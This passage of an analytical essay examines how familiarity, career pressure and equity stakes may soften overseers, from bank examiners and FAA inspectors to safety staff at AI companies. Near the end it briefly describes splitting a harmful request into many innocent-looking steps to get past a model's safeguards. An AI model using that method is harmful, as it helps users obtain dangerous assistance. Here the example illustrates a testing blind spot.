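A computer also rated each company from its accounts and repayment record, and those ratings showed no such pattern. The officers' ratings improved even when the third-year handover did not happen, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them.

The officer's career explains the optimism better than affection does, since affection should have made it at least as strong in the third year, when she had known the borrower longest. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. But the harm to an officer's career was two to four times larger if a successor revealed the bad news, so an officer who expected to be replaced did better to report it herself. New officers were not penalized for downgrades in their first six months, because nobody blamed them for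 the company's condition.

Two further results fit this explanation. The approaching handover had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less need to build a reputation. The pattern was also stronger among officers who had made more loans and so had more past decisions to defend. In accountants' terms, this is closer to a self-review threat than a familiarity threat. Affection may still have played a part in the first two years, but if so, officers set it aside once they had something to lose by staying silent.

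The sharp recovery also suggests that officers had known more than they reported, so that in the detection and reporting formula, d had stayed high while r fell. But the records can't rule out that officers began to investigate properly only near the end. The same doubt applies to the Chinese audit partners who required more corrections in their last year.

### When the successor has nothing to check

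A successor can expose only what she can verify. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied crop loans from an Indian state-owned bank, which also moves its officers after about three years. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so an officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest and had relatives or neighbours who would help after a bad harvest. She left hardly any written evidence of how she decided. Each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, so an officer near the end of her posting knew that someone else would collect it.

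Loans from an officer's last six months were 10% more likely to default than her earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues argue that officers stopped taking care because the bank couldn't tell who was to blame when a farmer failed to repay. The officer who made the loan might have chosen the borrower badly, or the next officer might have made little effort to collect.

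The farmers most likely defaulted because the officer had chosen them carelessly, since she expected to be gone. Two comparisons count against the idea that they defaulted because they had lost an officer they knew. Rotation did the same harm whether or not the farmer had dealt with the officer before. Loans that were due to pass to a successor also did worse when the officer stayed on after all, even though the relationship continued.

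The bank did have one reliable record, of whether a farmer had defaulted on an earlier loan. Near the end of a posting, officers became less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted, as we would expect if they feared what a successor would find in the files. The approaching handover also made them less careful about anything the files didn't record.

The Argentine and Indian results are consistent with each other. Rotation checks a reviewer who leaves evidence behind, but it can make things worse where the important judgments exist only in her head. There is little evidence from either bank that officers grew fond of their borrowers.

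### Bank examiners from different agencies

Bank examiners inspect banks for the government and rate their safety. Unlike loan officers, they have no loans of their own to defend, but former insiders have accused some of them of growing too close to the banks. This is hard to test when a bank can choose its regulator, because badly run banks may pick the more lenient one.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American state-chartered commercial banks that could not choose which regulator supervised them, because state and federal regulators took turns on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state regulators did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, which suggests that they had been making their finances look better to the state. States with more lenient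 regulators had more bank failures.

State examiners know that federal examiners will look at the same bank next. The prospect of a successor made loan officers in Argentina candid, but it didn't close the gap here, possibly because a state examiner's career doesn't depend on what a federal agency finds.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to capture by the industry and part to staff characteristics. They compare agencies, which differ in much more than their closeness to the banks, and they don't follow individual examiners over time. Their study is good evidence that some supervisors are softer than others on the same bank, but only weak evidence that familiarity is the cause.

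Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, found signs that closeness helps. They analysed 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They built a model that predicted each rating from the previous rating, the company's finances and market prices. The model accounted for 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They then looked at when examiners' ratings differed from the model's predictions.

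Examiners who visited the bank differed from the model by 0.027 of a grade more than those who worked from a distance, about 12% of the average difference. Examiners based at least 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the model. The effect of visiting came mostly from companies without traded shares, about which outsiders know least. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore conclude that nearby examiners learn things that aren't in the figures.

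This is plausible, but a departure from the model can also be a mistake or a favour. The banks that examiners rated generously later had slightly more bad loans, by 0.1 percentage points against an average of 1.3%. If the examiners had been acting on private good news, those banks should have done better than the model predicted, so the generous ratings don't look like superior knowledge. Beyhaghi and colleagues think that leniency encouraged the banks to take risks. Being near a bank seems to give examiners more information without ensuring that they interpret it well.

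Other research supports keeping examiners near the banks they check. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found in 2021 that banks became riskier after supervisors closed a nearby office and examiners had to come from further away.

Changes in the general mood also shifted ratings about ten times as much as distance did. Examiners were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the model during the global financial crisis, and 0.08 stricter in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules. Some examiners were also tougher than others at every bank they rated. A researcher who followed one examiner from 2005 to 2008 and saw the ratings soften might blame familiarity for a change across the whole system.

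### Grant reviewers judging their own field

Most of these studies can show that closeness changed a verdict, but they have trouble measuring both the knowledge it added and the bias it introduced. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, estimated both for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Committees of working scientists score its grant applications. A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant can judge the proposal better, but also has a reason to want that line of research funded.

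The detailed figures come from an earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers almost 100,000 applications. Li starts with a simple model. A committee should fund a project if its expected quality is higher than U, the value of the best other use of the money. A reviewer from another field recommends it on that basis. A reviewer from the same field gets a personal benefit, B, from seeing it funded, and so recommends it when

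expected quality > U − B

If the committee's threshold U is 60 and the reviewer's bias B is 5, this reviewer will support projects that score between 55 and 60, which the committee would rather reject. But the reviewer also estimates quality more accurately. Bias raises the chances of both strong and weak applicants, whereas expertise helps only the strong ones and hurts the weak. In the model, a committee that knows the bias is very large ignores the reviewer and so gets no benefit from the expertise.

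Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so comparing applicants with and without such reviewers would confuse closeness with merit. To separate the two, Li used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who have less influence. Suppose two applicants at the same meeting have each been cited by three committee members, but two of the first applicant's three are permanent and only one of the second's is. The applicants should be about equally good, but the first has more influential close reviewers.

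Li measured the quality of both rejected and funded projects by searching for articles that matched the titles of the applications and counting how often other scientists cited them. This was possible because applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the work by the time they apply. Li used only articles published too soon after the review for the grant to have improved them.

With the total number of close reviewers held constant, each additional permanent one raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same gain as from improving the project's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. The reviewers were biased but also better informed, as committees with close permanent members were better at telling strong projects in those members' areas from weak ones.

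Closeness to a subject doesn't always make reviewers generous. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and assigned proposals to evaluators at random, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) point out in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* that an experiment with this result was blinded. Experts who don't know whose work they are reading may mainly notice its faults. NIH reviewers know who is applying, so the reviewers in Li's data may favour particular scientists or their camp more than a topic, although the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

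Li estimated that if committees had treated applicants with close permanent reviewers like everyone else, bias would have fallen but the quality of funded research would have dropped by 2–3%. In the published version, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality here, because scientists in a small field cite one another. Reviewers who seem to recognize quality may partly be favoring work that fits a taste they share with the people who later cite it.

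Li's measure captures how closely the reviewers' and applicants' research is related, not friendship or long service, and many of the reviewers may never have met the applicants they cited. In a 2017 interview for the American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, Li also warned that a "clubby" field can put off newcomers, an effect that the estimate leaves out. The close reviewers also shared the decision with a committee that typically had 25 or more members. Up to three people read an application first, then the whole committee discussed the stronger ones and voted anonymously. An agency that let the best-informed reviewer decide alone would get the same knowledge, but without other members to outvote that reviewer's bias.

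## Case reports on overseers stationed inside the organisations they watch

Some overseers work inside the organisations they watch, unlike grant reviewers, who may never meet the applicant, or auditors, who leave when the audit is done. Bank examiners have had desks inside the largest American banks, nuclear inspectors work at one plant for years, and some Boeing employees certify Boeing's aircraft on the government's behalf. Much of the evidence about these overseers comes from official inquiries and journalism, which can trace a single decision through meetings, emails and testimony in a way that studies of company records cannot.

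Inquiries usually begin because something went wrong, so investigators seldom examine embedded oversight that works well. Suppose that five of 100 teams of embedded overseers fail, and investigators find friendly relations in four of the five. If relations were just as friendly in 76 of the other 95 teams, then friendly teams failed no more often than the rest, but an inquiry into the failures alone would not reveal this. Cases can therefore show how softening happens and what people nearby noticed, but not how often it happens. Witnesses also know the outcome, and may remember warning signs that seemed trivial at the time.

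### The New York Fed and the banks it supervised

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why it had not foreseen the financial crisis. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Beim interviewed dozens of employees and found examiners who feared contradicting their bosses, and layers of review that weakened their findings. Some staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so found fewer problems and pursued them less forcefully.

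One manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Senior officers asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused. The report was meant to stay confidential, but the commission investigating the crisis published it in 2011.

Beim explained his findings at a 2014 hearing, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). He had found a great deal of timidity at the New York Fed, but no evidence that it put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He gave three reasons for the timidity. Examiners get ahead by agreeing with their bosses and colleagues, they may hope for a better-paid job at a bank, and they need bankers to explain what the numbers mean. An examiner can demand documents, but a banker who feels attacked may hand them over without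 explaining them. As a banker around 1980, Beim had spent several hours teaching a New York Fed team about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, and they still left with only an elementary understanding.

The first of these reasons is pressure from the regulator's own management, and the second is self-interest. Only the last comes from the working relationship, and it doesn't require the examiner to like anyone. Beim told ProPublica that people naturally want good relations with those they see every day, and that this can turn into capture. But he thought the most important remedy was a three-year ban on regulators taking jobs in the industry. His evidence was largely what staff told him soon after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation.

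### Carmen Segarra's recordings

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her about seven months later, after she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

Several of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. Goldman agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which made Santander's finances look stronger. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous about it. But the New York Fed's top lawyer had warned him against claiming powers the Fed didn't have, and when the team met the executives, it dropped its most promising question after one answer. Afterwards an examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage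 Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. The worry had some basis, because although banks must by law answer the New York Fed's questions, examiners can only ask about deals they know of.

Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Fed's guidance. Specialists stationed at other banks agreed, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present. Then a colleague on the Goldman team pointed to a section on conflicts in the bank's code of conduct. In a recorded 40-minute meeting, Silva pressed Segarra to stop saying that there was no policy. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Silva fired her a week later.

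The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra solely for poor performance and that she had never been an examiner before. It also said that her own court filings showed the facts didn't support her, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. The recordings partly support the complaints about Segarra's manner, since she sometimes cut people off, including her bosses. But two compliance experts told ProPublica that Goldman's code fell short of the Fed's guidance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the law she had sued under, so the ruling did not settle who was right.

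Whoever was right, the recordings are weak evidence of a familiarity threat. Silva had never worked as an examiner before he took over the Goldman team, and the pressure on Segarra came from her own managers and colleagues. She also worked inside Goldman for seven months without softening her view of it, although that is a short time.

The best sign of familiarity is a split within the team. Some examiners had until recently been called "relationship managers" and had handled the regulator's contact with the bank. Segarra thought their assessments of Goldman were too favourable, and Beim had heard similar complaints in 2009. But the two sides of the team were competing for control of examinations, so each had a reason to criticise the other.

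Events at JPMorgan also suggest that management was the larger problem. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes embedded examiners who complained that they were being blocked from doing their jobs, and some asked for transfers. Beim told senators that, in this account, a New York Fed manager had stopped the Fed's own risk specialists from investigating the bank's trading losses. If so, people in daily contact with the bank wanted to be tougher than their manager did.

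Dudley told the senators that examiners had to move to another institution after three to five years and now spent more time at headquarters, both of which limit closeness. He had also made willingness to speak up part of their annual reviews, which addresses pressure from above. Later checks gave mixed results. The Federal Reserve Board (2015) reported that 95% of the staff interviewed for a review felt able to raise differing opinions, though there was no formal process for doing so. In a survey by the system's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2016), 71.8% of staff who supervised large banks answered favourably when asked about speaking up safely. Staff may have given more reassuring answers in an interview than in a questionnaire.

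### Case managers at the deposit insurer

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises thousands of mostly smaller banks. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), a study of capture risks at the agency, sets out how a bank might influence examiners without offering them money. The bank could exploit the social ties examiners form while working there, or make cooperation pleasant and disagreement so unpleasant that examiners soften their findings to avoid another argument. GAO drew these possibilities from academic research and did not claim to have seen them at the FDIC.

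After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, GAO interviewed 109 examiners at three regulators for *Bank Supervision* (2024). At the FDIC, each large bank has a case manager, who is its main point of contact and reviews the examiners' reports. The other two regulators move people in similar jobs every five years, but the FDIC did not require its case managers to move. Examiners at two of the banks GAO selected described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been inappropriate.

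Examiners also said that managers had changed or deleted findings without asking them. One examiner in charge only learned that findings were missing when the final report was on its way to the bank. But GAO also records that one team said management had added a violation without explanation or supporting evidence. Some of the problems may therefore have come from high-handed management rather than sympathy for bankers.

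The case managers were not always on site, so they were often less embedded than the examiners who complained about them. But they could stay with a bank longer than the examiners in charge, whom the FDIC rotated. At small banks, those examiners could lead no more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. This pattern would fit an effect of tenure, but GAO's published account doesn't give the tenure of the case managers accused of bias, and its sample of banks was not representative.

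The FDIC rejected the call for rotation, arguing that case managers are themselves a defence against capture because they check the examiners' work. That is a reasonable description of the job, but it leaves open who checks a case manager who has grown too close to a bank. GAO renewed the call in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the FDIC's chairman. By then the FDIC had adopted another GAO proposal, that case managers consult the examination team before making substantive changes to findings.

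### Southwest's missed inspections

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 of its Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance let the planes keep carrying passengers for several more days, although the rules required Southwest to ground them until it had checked them. Mechanics later found cracks in some of the planes. The public learned of this in March 2008, when the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

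The US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline. Southwest's liaison with the office was a former FAA inspector who had worked there and knew its staff and procedures. The former auditors whom Daoust and Malsch interviewed similarly knew the visiting auditors' methods. The Southwest case has clearer signs of familiarity than the recordings from Goldman.

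Yet two inspectors from the same office, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress. Boutris had been raising concerns about Southwest's maintenance records for years. Both men had dealt with the airline and remained independent, so exposure to it did not soften every inspector's judgment. The supervisor's leniency mattered more because he had the authority to block their work.

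FAA leaders' policy toward airlines may also have contributed. The agency had encouraged its staff to treat airlines as customers, and it relied on airlines to report their own violations in return for milder treatment. The inspector general found that the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety orders since 1999. Better supervision from headquarters could have exposed the problem sooner, whatever the cause. The inspector general recommended rotating supervisory inspectors, which would limit any one inspector's influence but would not change the agency's policy toward airlines.

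### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The people who approved parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf were closer still, because Boeing employed them. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do this work, and since 2009 Boeing has chosen most of these people itself. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

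The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 investigation report cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did this work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers are more useful than most testimony in such cases because Boeing collected them before the crashes.

The committee also found that several of these employees had failed to tell the FAA things they knew, for example that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later implicated in both crashes activated unexpectedly. They may have feared for their careers, sincerely believed that the design was safe, or assumed that someone else would report the problem. Only sincere belief in the design's safety would be a sign of softer judgment, and given the survey, fear is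 at least as likely an explanation.

An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the review work to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. Among the overseers in these cases, the Boeing employees most resemble embedded safety staff, because the company they reviewed also paid them. For these employees, pressure from management is better documented than any fondness for colleagues.

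The House investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. Those managers were government employees, so taking overseers off a company's payroll does not by itself make them independent.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at American plants in the late 1970s, and extended the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Visiting inspectors had depended heavily on the plants' own records. A resident can watch a repair, walk through the control room unannounced, and be there when something breaks.

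The NRC treats familiarity as a risk of this arrangement and tries to limit it while keeping the daily presence that makes residents useful. Residents normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. They may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and the NRC restricts their social contact with plant staff. Their managers visit to check that they are still objective, and specialists from regional offices carry out some inspections.

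The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Deposits from the leak had been visible for years. An NRC task force and a later GAO review both examined why inspectors had not acted. GAO found that the NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and that the resident inspectors knew of some symptoms but did not recognise how serious they were.

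That is softer judgment, but it doesn't require sympathy. Inspectors who trust a plant because of its record will ask fewer questions about a stain, and so will inspectors who have never learned what such a stain can mean. The second group needs training, and moving those residents to another plant would not solve the problem.

Another lapse happened at NRC headquarters, far from the plant. In late 2001 staff there considered ordering Davis-Besse to shut down early for an inspection, but agreed to let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost had strongly influenced this decision, although the agency's chairman disputed that. If the inspector general was right, these officials made allowances for the company without ever having worked beside its engineers.

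### Reporters embedded with troops

When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, several hundred journalists travelled with military units while others covered the war independently. Researchers could therefore compare embedded and independent journalists covering the same events, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The inquiries into banks, airlines and power plants don't allow this comparison.

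In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), Michael Pfau and colleagues analysed newspaper coverage from the first five days of the invasion of Iraq. Embedded reporters wrote more favourably about the military and about individual soldiers than other reporters did. If embedding caused the difference, it did so within days, which fits Bauer's finding that auditors can become attached to a client before a long relationship develops.

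The embedded reporters also saw different things. Andrew Lindner's *Among the Troops* (2009) compared 742 articles by 156 reporters. Those travelling with units relied heavily on soldiers as sources and wrote mostly about the soldiers' experience, while those stationed in Baghdad wrote more about damage and civilian deaths. An embedded reporter could describe the troops fairly and still miss what happened to a family whose street the unit had passed through.

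Neither comparison is an experiment, because editors and reporters had some choice over who went where, and people who admired the military may have been keener to join a unit. The embedded reporters also depended on the troops for food, transport and protection, so gratitude, fear and a restricted view could all have made their coverage kinder. The content analyses can't separate these causes. They make it fairly likely that living alongside people changes what an observer reports about them. But a favourable article about soldiers may still be accurate, and neither study measured whether embedded reporters overlooked misconduct they could have seen.

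## What ties safety staff to the AI companies they check

Safety staff may depend on an AI company for years, and in more ways than embedded reporters depended on the troops around them for a few weeks. Many joined because they believe in the company's goals. The company usually pays them partly in its shares, and they trained in the same field as the developers whose models they test. These ties exist from the first day and don't require a reviewer to like anyone, so tenure would be a poor measure of them.

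### A moral reason to approve

A safety researcher may well think the world will be better off if the company they check beats its competitors, which auditors rarely think about a client. The usual argument is that someone will build very powerful AI soon, and that a careful company should get there first because the leader can set standards and spend time on safety. If that is right, slowing the careful company down is dangerous.

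Suppose a reviewer thinks that releasing a model now carries a 1% chance of serious harm, but that a three-month delay would carry a 2% chance because a careless rival would take the lead. On these invented figures, approval is the safer choice. But only the first figure is based on tests, and the second is a guess about another company. If new tests raise the first figure to 3%, she can still justify approval by deciding that the rival is more careless than she had thought. People accept welcome conclusions too easily, as Moore and colleagues argue about auditors, and this conclusion also lets the reviewer feel that she is acting responsibly.

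The companies' own documents support the argument. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that the company's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. By law, Anthropic must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. An employee who accepts all this has both a commercial and a moral reason not to slow the company down. OpenAI has a similar ideal. It started as a nonprofit for the "benefit of all humanity", as Caputo (2024) recalls in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies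 About Self-Regulation*.

The best reply to the worry about familiarity is that safety jobs attract people who already care about risk. Someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to apply for a job testing whether it is dangerous. Safety staff may therefore start out stricter than most reviewers, and might still be stricter than their replacements even after softening a good deal.

Safety staff can also influence developers. A developer who eats lunch every day with someone who worries about a model may take the danger more seriously than one who only talks to other developers. Social identity theory allows for this, since people who come to see each other as "us" can each move towards the other's views. Critics of these jobs answer that safety staff will shift more because they have less power than the executives they work for. A company could find out by asking safety staff and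 developers the same confidential questions about each model's risks every year and, if their answers converged, checking which group's had changed more.

It also matters whether staff are loyal to the purpose or to the company. Herda and Lavelle found that auditors who were committed to serving a client well were more objective, while those who identified with the client were less so. If safety staff saw convincing evidence that a rival had become just as careful as their own company, those who care mainly about safety should feel less need to hurry. Anyone who still insisted that their own company must lead would probably be loyal to the company.

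Reminding auditors of their professional identity made them stricter in Bauer's experiments, but this may work less well with safety staff at AI companies. An auditor's profession is separate from the client, whereas safety staff share their mission with the company they check. Reminding them of that mission could make them more careful about a release or more eager to see the company win.

### What the shares are worth

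Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company sold them at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, each option was worth about $80, and the options and awards together were worth about $235 billion, close to the $232 billion reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026).

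Divided equally among about 5,300 employees, this comes to roughly $44 million each. That average is misleading because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees each hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical holding nearer $10 million. Safety staff could hold more or less than that.

An invented example shows what such holdings could do to a review. A reviewer owns $3 million of her employer's shares, and she believes that delaying a model would lower the company's value by 5%:

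cost to the reviewer = $3,000,000 × 0.05 = $150,000

With $10 million in shares, she would lose $500,000. But she rarely decides alone. If her objection raises the chance of a delay by 20 percentage points, her expected loss on the smaller holding is $30,000, which is still a lot to lose for writing an honest memo.

In the laboratory experiments by Moore and colleagues, pay mainly affected public statements, but in the one with audit partners it mainly affected private judgment. Equity could therefore soften a safety reviewer's reporting, her judgment or both. Stock analysts who own shares in a company they cover seem to work harder on it and set more optimistic price targets.

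A public share price could strengthen the tie, because staff can now check every day what they stand to lose. It could also weaken it, because large daily price swings make it hard for a reviewer to tell what one delayed model did to her wealth. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's shares fell by 8.5% on their second day of trading, which would have cost someone with $3 million in shares about $255,000.

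### Who can sell, and when

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, a process called vesting that commonly takes four years at technology companies, and they lose any unvested shares if they leave. A reviewer who fears dismissal therefore risks losing shares as well as her salary. Under the accountants' codes, that would be both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat.

Even vested shares can be hard to sell. According to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. Canelakes reports that most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, though the wait could end sooner, after the company reports its early 2027 results. The founders must wait up to a year.

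A limit on when employees can sell their shares is useful because it makes it harder for a reviewer to profit from a faulty launch. If she could sell everything the week after the launch, she would gain even if the faults came to light a month later. But if she has to hold her shares for six months, she also can't reduce her stake, so any launch delay during that time lowers the value of nearly everything she holds.

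OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so its staff have mostly had to wait for the company to organise a sale. In October 2025 about 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 36氪. About 75 people sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others received $8.3 million on average. Only employees who had held their shares for at least two years could take part. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more from current and former staff in August 2026. A company that runs these sales decides when staff can sell and how much each of them can sell, which gives it much more control than an employer has when its shares trade on a stock exchange.

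OpenAI's exit terms gave it some control over staff even after they left. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the clause and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

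This episode is good evidence that equity can give a company power over what people say after they leave. It is weaker evidence about reviews by current staff, because many employees reportedly learned of the terms only when they resigned, and a clause they hadn't heard of can't have softened their earlier work.

The best reply to worries about equity is that money can also make people independent. A researcher with $8 million in the bank can afford to be fired, while a colleague who has just taken out a mortgage may not. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) gives a headline figure of about $14 billion for the shares OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold by June 2026, so a fair number of people have this freedom. If the reply is right, the financial tie should be strongest for recent recruits and weaken as people vest and sell, whereas the effect of familiarity is usually expected to grow over time.

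Some employees choose to keep their shares, though. An Anthropic share sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5–6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. According to 金融界, this may have been because some employees expected a better price after the public listing. Employees who hold on to shares for that reason have a growing financial stake in the company's success.

### Would shareholders fear a disaster more than a delay?

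A catastrophe could destroy the company's value, so an employee with shares has a selfish reason to prevent one. Suppose that releasing the model now carries some chance, p, of a disaster that would wipe out 60% of the company's value, and that the delay would remove that risk. The reviewer with $3 million would gain from the delay only if

p × 60% > 5%

which means a p above about 8.3%. Most people outside the company would want it to wait at a far lower risk than that. So her shares do make her fear a disaster, but not nearly as much as the public would want her to.

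The gap arises because most of the harm would fall on other people. A shareholder can lose no more than her shares are worth. If they are worth $3 million, she loses $3 million on them whether a model ruins the company by causing $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion. She may also be among the victims, and she probably cares about strangers, but she would have these good reasons for caution without owning any shares.

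Options can encourage more risk-taking than shares because the holder loses nothing more once the share price falls below the option's fixed purchase price. Anthropic's old options have an average purchase price of $2.91, so this hardly applies to most of them. If the share price halved from $83 to $41.50, such an option would lose about 52% of its value, much like a share. An employee whose options had a purchase price near $83 would have more reason to take risks.

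Many Anthropic employees plan to give some of their shares away. Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that groups working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope to benefit.

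Pledging shares to charity reduces what the reviewer personally stands to lose, but it can increase what she thinks is at stake. Suppose she pledges $1 million of her $3 million in shares, and the company adds another $3 million in shares. If the company's value falls by 5%, she loses $100,000 on the shares she keeps, instead of $150,000. But her chosen charities lose $200,000, which might have paid for malaria nets. The combined loss is $300,000, twice what it would have been without the pledge.

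A reviewer who would be ashamed to approve a risky model for her own profit may feel differently if she has pledged her shares to buy malaria nets. Her financial interest then becomes another moral reason to approve, like the company's mission, and is harder to recognise as a conflict of interest. This argument is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. A pledge may instead make some donors care less about the share price. If staff give shares to AI safety groups, people outside the company who might otherwise criticise it will also benefit from a higher price.

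The founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, but the pledges don't remove their financial interest in a release. According to Canelakes, the securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

### The same training and the same blind spots

Safety staff and developers often come from the same graduate programmes, use the same software and go to the same conferences. They also write papers together. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited both the people who built the model and those who tested its safety. The circle can be small enough that colleagues knew each other as students. Pollard reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who later helped to found Anthropic, shared a car to a fellowship event as doctoral students.

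This technical kinship can create sympathy. A reviewer may hesitate to criticise a friend's method, or one from a paper she helped write. The job market may add to the pressure, because an AI safety researcher's next job is quite likely to be at another AI company or on another team at the current one. But it isn't clear what those employers want. A product team may avoid someone known for blocking releases, while a rival's safety team may be keen to hire someone who found a serious fault. At Moody's, accurate analysts did better in their careers, but analysts who made more downgrades did worse.

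Reviewers who feel no sympathy for the developers can still miss faults, because people who learned the same methods tend to overlook the same things. For example, if everyone in the field tests safeguards by sending a model one harmful request at a time, neither the developers nor the reviewer may discover that the model will help with the same task when a user splits it into twenty innocent-looking steps.

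Suppose a model has 100 faults and the developers' tests find 80 of them. A reviewer who uses different methods and finds 80% of the remaining 20 leaves only four undetected. Now suppose the reviewer has the same training as the developers, and 15 of those 20 faults are of a kind that nobody with that training looks for. If she finds 80% of the other five, 16 faults remain. She reports everything she finds, so in the detection and reporting formula r is perfect but d is low, and more courage would not help her report faults she hasn't found.

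Sympathy and shared blind spots should lead to different mistakes. Sympathy should make a reviewer more lenient towards her own colleagues than towards a rival company, so her mistakes should mostly help her colleagues. Shared blind spots should make her miss the same kind of fault at both companies, and should also cause false alarms about models that are safer than they look.

Friendships and shared methods also need different remedies. Moving a reviewer from Anthropic to OpenAI would separate her from her friends, but she would probably still use the same methods. An outside evaluator may use them as well. METR, which tests models for several AI companies, was started by Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher. To find what the whole field overlooks, a company needs people with different training, such as fraud investigators or accident engineers.

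However, people from other fields may not understand what they are checking. The NIH reviewers who favoured their own area were also better judges of it. Few people outside AI have the expertise to test what a model can do.

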